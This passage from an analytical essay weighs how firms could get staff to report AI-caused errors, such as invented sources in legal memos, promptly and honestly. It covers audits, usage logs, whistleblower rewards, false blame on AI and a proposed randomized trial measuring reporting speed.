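These reforms may have avoided making drivers less careful because they kept liability for the crash and removed only a penalty for something else that staying at the scene would reveal. The closest equivalent for the associate is the AI-use penalty. If people at a firm no longer thought less of colleagues who use AI, it would be easier to admit an AI-caused error, but the penalty for the error itself would stay the same. That change may not be enough on its own. If it reduced the reputational penalty from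 2 to 0.5, the total penalty for reporting would still be 4 at the original sanction, compared with 2 for silence. But it is a sensible change to make first, because it gives nobody a reason to check less.

### Finding errors without a confession

Audits can reveal an error even if its author says nothing, and they give authors more reason to report errors themselves. Suppose the firm checks a random 10% of its memos and finds 90% of the invented sources in those it checks. The detection probability rises from 20% to about 27%. At the original penalties, an associate is better off reporting an error than staying silent only if that probability is above 55%, so the firm would have to audit almost half of its memos. With immunity and confidentiality, the threshold falls to 10%. The original 20% already exceeds that, so the firm would need no audits to persuade an associate who already knew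 about an error to report it.

A credible threat to check people's reports may do more to make them honest than asking them to promise honesty. *Threats, Pledges, and Asset Misreporting* describes experiments with 599 applicants for welfare benefits in 26 Indonesian villages, who had to state what they owned. Applicants were less likely to understate their assets when warned that officials might verify their answers, but asking them to pledge honesty had no such effect. They were describing their wealth rather than admitting a mistake, but the result gives a firm some reason to fund audits before honesty training.

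Models differ on whether audits should be a surprise. Kim's *Time to Come Clean?* (2015) found that random inspections are not always better than scheduled ones when a company can choose when to disclose. Wang, de Véricourt and Sun's 2024 model generally favors random audits when people can easily hide a problem, which is closer to the situation of an associate who can replace a source in a few minutes.

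An organization with few auditors can also choose whom to audit. A. Marcel Oestreich, writing about environmental enforcement, argues that purely random audits are a poor choice for an underfunded agency. The agency can instead base audits on past violations or on how a company's reports compare with those of its competitors. A firm could look first at departments that use AI heavily but report almost no errors. The departments that report errors most openly would then not attract extra scrutiny for doing so.

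Automatic citation checks are cheap enough to run on every memo. They work best before a memo goes out, when an invented source that they catch is still a near miss. The software could also send the prompt, output and model version straight to the firm's reviewers, so the associate wouldn't have to confess or fill in a form. These checks rarely catch a real source that the AI tool has misread, so the firm would still depend on people to report subtler errors.

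A firm can also use an automatic check to prompt reports about old work. It might announce that in two weeks it will check last year's memos, and offer immunity for errors reported before then. Suppose the check will catch 90% of invented sources, and an author who never knew about one loses 6 when it is found. The author's expected loss from an error is then 5.4 if they remain unaware of it, compared with 1 if they find and report it. If 2% of memos contain such an error, searching reduces the expected loss by 0.088 per memo, compared with 0.004 before the announcement. If the effort of 0.5 for reporting represents an hour's work, this reduction would justify about ten minutes of checking per memo.

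Usage logs preserve the evidence a developer needs and make it harder for staff to leave AI out when they explain an error. But logs can encourage staff to use tools the firm can't monitor. Suppose logging raises the chance that an error will be traced to the associate from 20% to 50%. The expected penalty for staying silent rises from 2 to 5 if the associate uses the firm's tool, but stays at 2 if the associate uses a personal account. Many workers already bring their own AI tools, so switching would be easy. The firm would then have no record of the prompt or output, and no admission of the error.

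Li and Zhao recommend deciding who may read the original accounts and whether to keep records for learning separate from disciplinary records. They warn that people may withhold or sanitize reports of a failure if a permanent record links it to their name. A firm could let only its reviewers open a log, and only after a report or when an audit selects that memo. Managers would see which faults recur but not who encountered them. A court could still order the firm to produce the logs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that fear of liability already leads companies to bury the findings of investigations.

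### Paying for reports

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites a review of experiments which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Results were mixed on whether money weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

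Beri and Baker also measured how long people take to report wrongdoing, which few studies do. They studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, and at least 67% first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is slow compared with a 10-day deadline, but reporting an employer's fraud can be much more dangerous than reporting an invented source. Employers or others retaliated against at least 57% of the whistleblowers. Half made their first report inside the organization, while at least 83% made their last one to an outsider, which suggests that unanswered internal reports caused long delays. The sample includes only famous cases in which someone spoke up. Few of the whistleblowers could have claimed a financial reward, so the study can't show whether rewards speed up reporting.

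Another way to speed up reports is to reward only the first. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes leniency programs for companies that secretly fix prices together. The first company to confess and provide evidence typically receives immunity or a much lower fine, so each has reason to fear that another will confess before it. This would work less well for the associate, because nobody else knows about the error. If the partner also found out, the two might race to report each other, and the team would then be less likely to discuss mistakes openly.

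Paying people to report their own errors is risky. If an associate loses 1 by reporting an error and the firm pays 1.5 for each report, the associate gains 0.5 by making an error and reporting it. A payment below 1 removes that gain but still reduces the associate's loss from making an error. A firm can more safely pay for near misses, because the author has already prevented the harm. But someone could keep prompting the tool until it invented a source, then claim the reward, so the firm should pay only for faults found during real work, and perhaps only for the first report of each.

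Many employers pay bonuses for low injury counts. One injury can cost a whole team its bonus, which gives colleagues a reason to discourage reports. Pransky and colleagues (1999) surveyed workers at three American industrial sites. More than 85% had work-related symptoms, but fewer than 5% had officially reported an injury or illness in the past year, and the researchers concluded that safety incentives had contributed to the underreporting. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed such schemes in 2012 and found little research on whether they affect reporting. Several experts thought that some schemes discouraged it, but the two studies that had tested this found no relationship. The evidence is mixed, but a bonus for departments that report no AI errors would still be a bad idea, because a department could earn it by hiding them.

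Employers and other organizations may prefer information to money. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes giving those who report access to anonymized industry-wide findings and legal protection for reports made in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. It adds that reporting systems may work better when reporters share an interest in the result or have legal protection. A law firm that could learn from shared findings which subjects its AI tool handles badly would have a practical reason to contribute, even without payment.

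### Trivial reports and errors wrongly blamed on AI

Immunity that covers only AI-caused errors gives people a reason to blame AI for their own. If an associate loses 5.5 by admitting a human error and 1 by admitting an AI error, one who misread a source loses 4.5 less by blaming the tool. The firm can remove this incentive by treating honest human errors just as leniently. It should also ask for the prompt and the original output.

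Some honest reporters won't have saved the AI's output, especially if they used an unapproved tool. Rejecting their reports would hide the errors the firm knows least about. The firm could accept these reports but count them separately until someone reproduces the fault. It could also check a random sample of all reports. If 4 out of 20 were human errors, about 80% of all reports would probably concern real AI faults, though a sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate.

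Trivial reports harm speed more than accuracy. Suppose a firm receives 200 reports a week and its reviewers can handle 50. After four weeks, 600 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 weeks if reviewers take them in order. By then, a client may have acted on a faulty memo. The firm could instead ask whether the work has been sent outside the firm and whether anyone is about to rely on it, and deal with those cases the same day. Software could group the rest by tool and type of fault.

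The SEC faces this problem on a larger scale. Beri and Baker report that it received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid 47 whistleblowers, about one for every 530 tips. The unpaid tips weren't necessarily false, since a useful tip may not lead to a penalty large enough for a reward, and cases can take years. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed, because companies have less reason to obey the law if they are punished either way. Associates would similarly have little reason to check their work if their firm accepted every claim that the AI was to blame.

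### A trial that would measure speed

*Global pharmacovigilance reporting* finds that manufacturers must report device-related deaths within 24 hours in China, 10 days in Canada and the European Union, 15 days in Japan and 30 days in the United States. Researchers could compare how quickly the same manufacturer reports similar faults in each country. But these deadlines apply to manufacturers, so the comparison would not show how long a nurse or doctor takes to decide whether to tell anyone.

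A randomized trial could measure that time directly. Professional firms that use the same AI tool would be assigned at random to one of four regimes:

- their existing rules
- immunity with no deadline
- immunity for reports within 10 days of finding the error
- the same 10-day immunity, plus a weekly question asking whether any errors have turned up.

Assigning each firm to a single group would prevent colleagues from working under different rules and comparing them. Comparing the second and third groups would test whether people wait to report errors when the offer of immunity stays open. All firms would keep the same kinds of logs so that differences in surveillance would not affect the result.

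Independent reviewers would check every memo 14 days after it went out and immediately tell the firm about any error that the memo's author had not reported. The reviewers would not knowingly leave a client with a faulty memo, because they would not look at it before then. The main result would be the share of all errors that authors reported within 1, 3, 7 and 14 days.

The average time to report would be misleading. If staff under one regime reported 5 of 100 errors, all on the first day, their average would be lower than that of staff who reported 60 of 100 after four days. Counting the unreported errors avoids this problem. Reviewers would also record the number of errors per 1,000 memos to see whether leniency had made people careless. They would compare each explanation with the saved output. An anonymous survey could cover unapproved tools.

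The reviews would make errors more likely to be discovered, which might persuade people to report them under any regime. The firms would have to promise not to punish anyone for an error that only the reviewers had found. Some staff would still worry about what the partner would think, so the trial would probably understate how much the regimes differ in firms without such reviews.

It would also need many memos. Suppose authors report 15% of errors within 14 days under existing rules, and researchers want a good chance of detecting a rise to 30%. They would need about 120 errors in each group if every error were independent, and perhaps 250 because people in the same firm behave alike. At an error rate of 2%, that means 12,500 memos per group, or 50,000 across all four groups. Fifty firms could supply them in a year if each produced 1,000, and a professional liability insurer might be able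 to recruit that many firms.

Hospitals could get an answer sooner. If 1% of the notes drafted by AI scribes contained a clinically important error, each group would need 25,000 notes to yield 250 errors. Fifty doctors who each see 25 patients a day would produce that many notes in 20 working days. Reviewers would then check the signed notes against recordings from consenting patients. At five minutes a note, this would take about 2,080 hours per group, roughly a year's work for one person.
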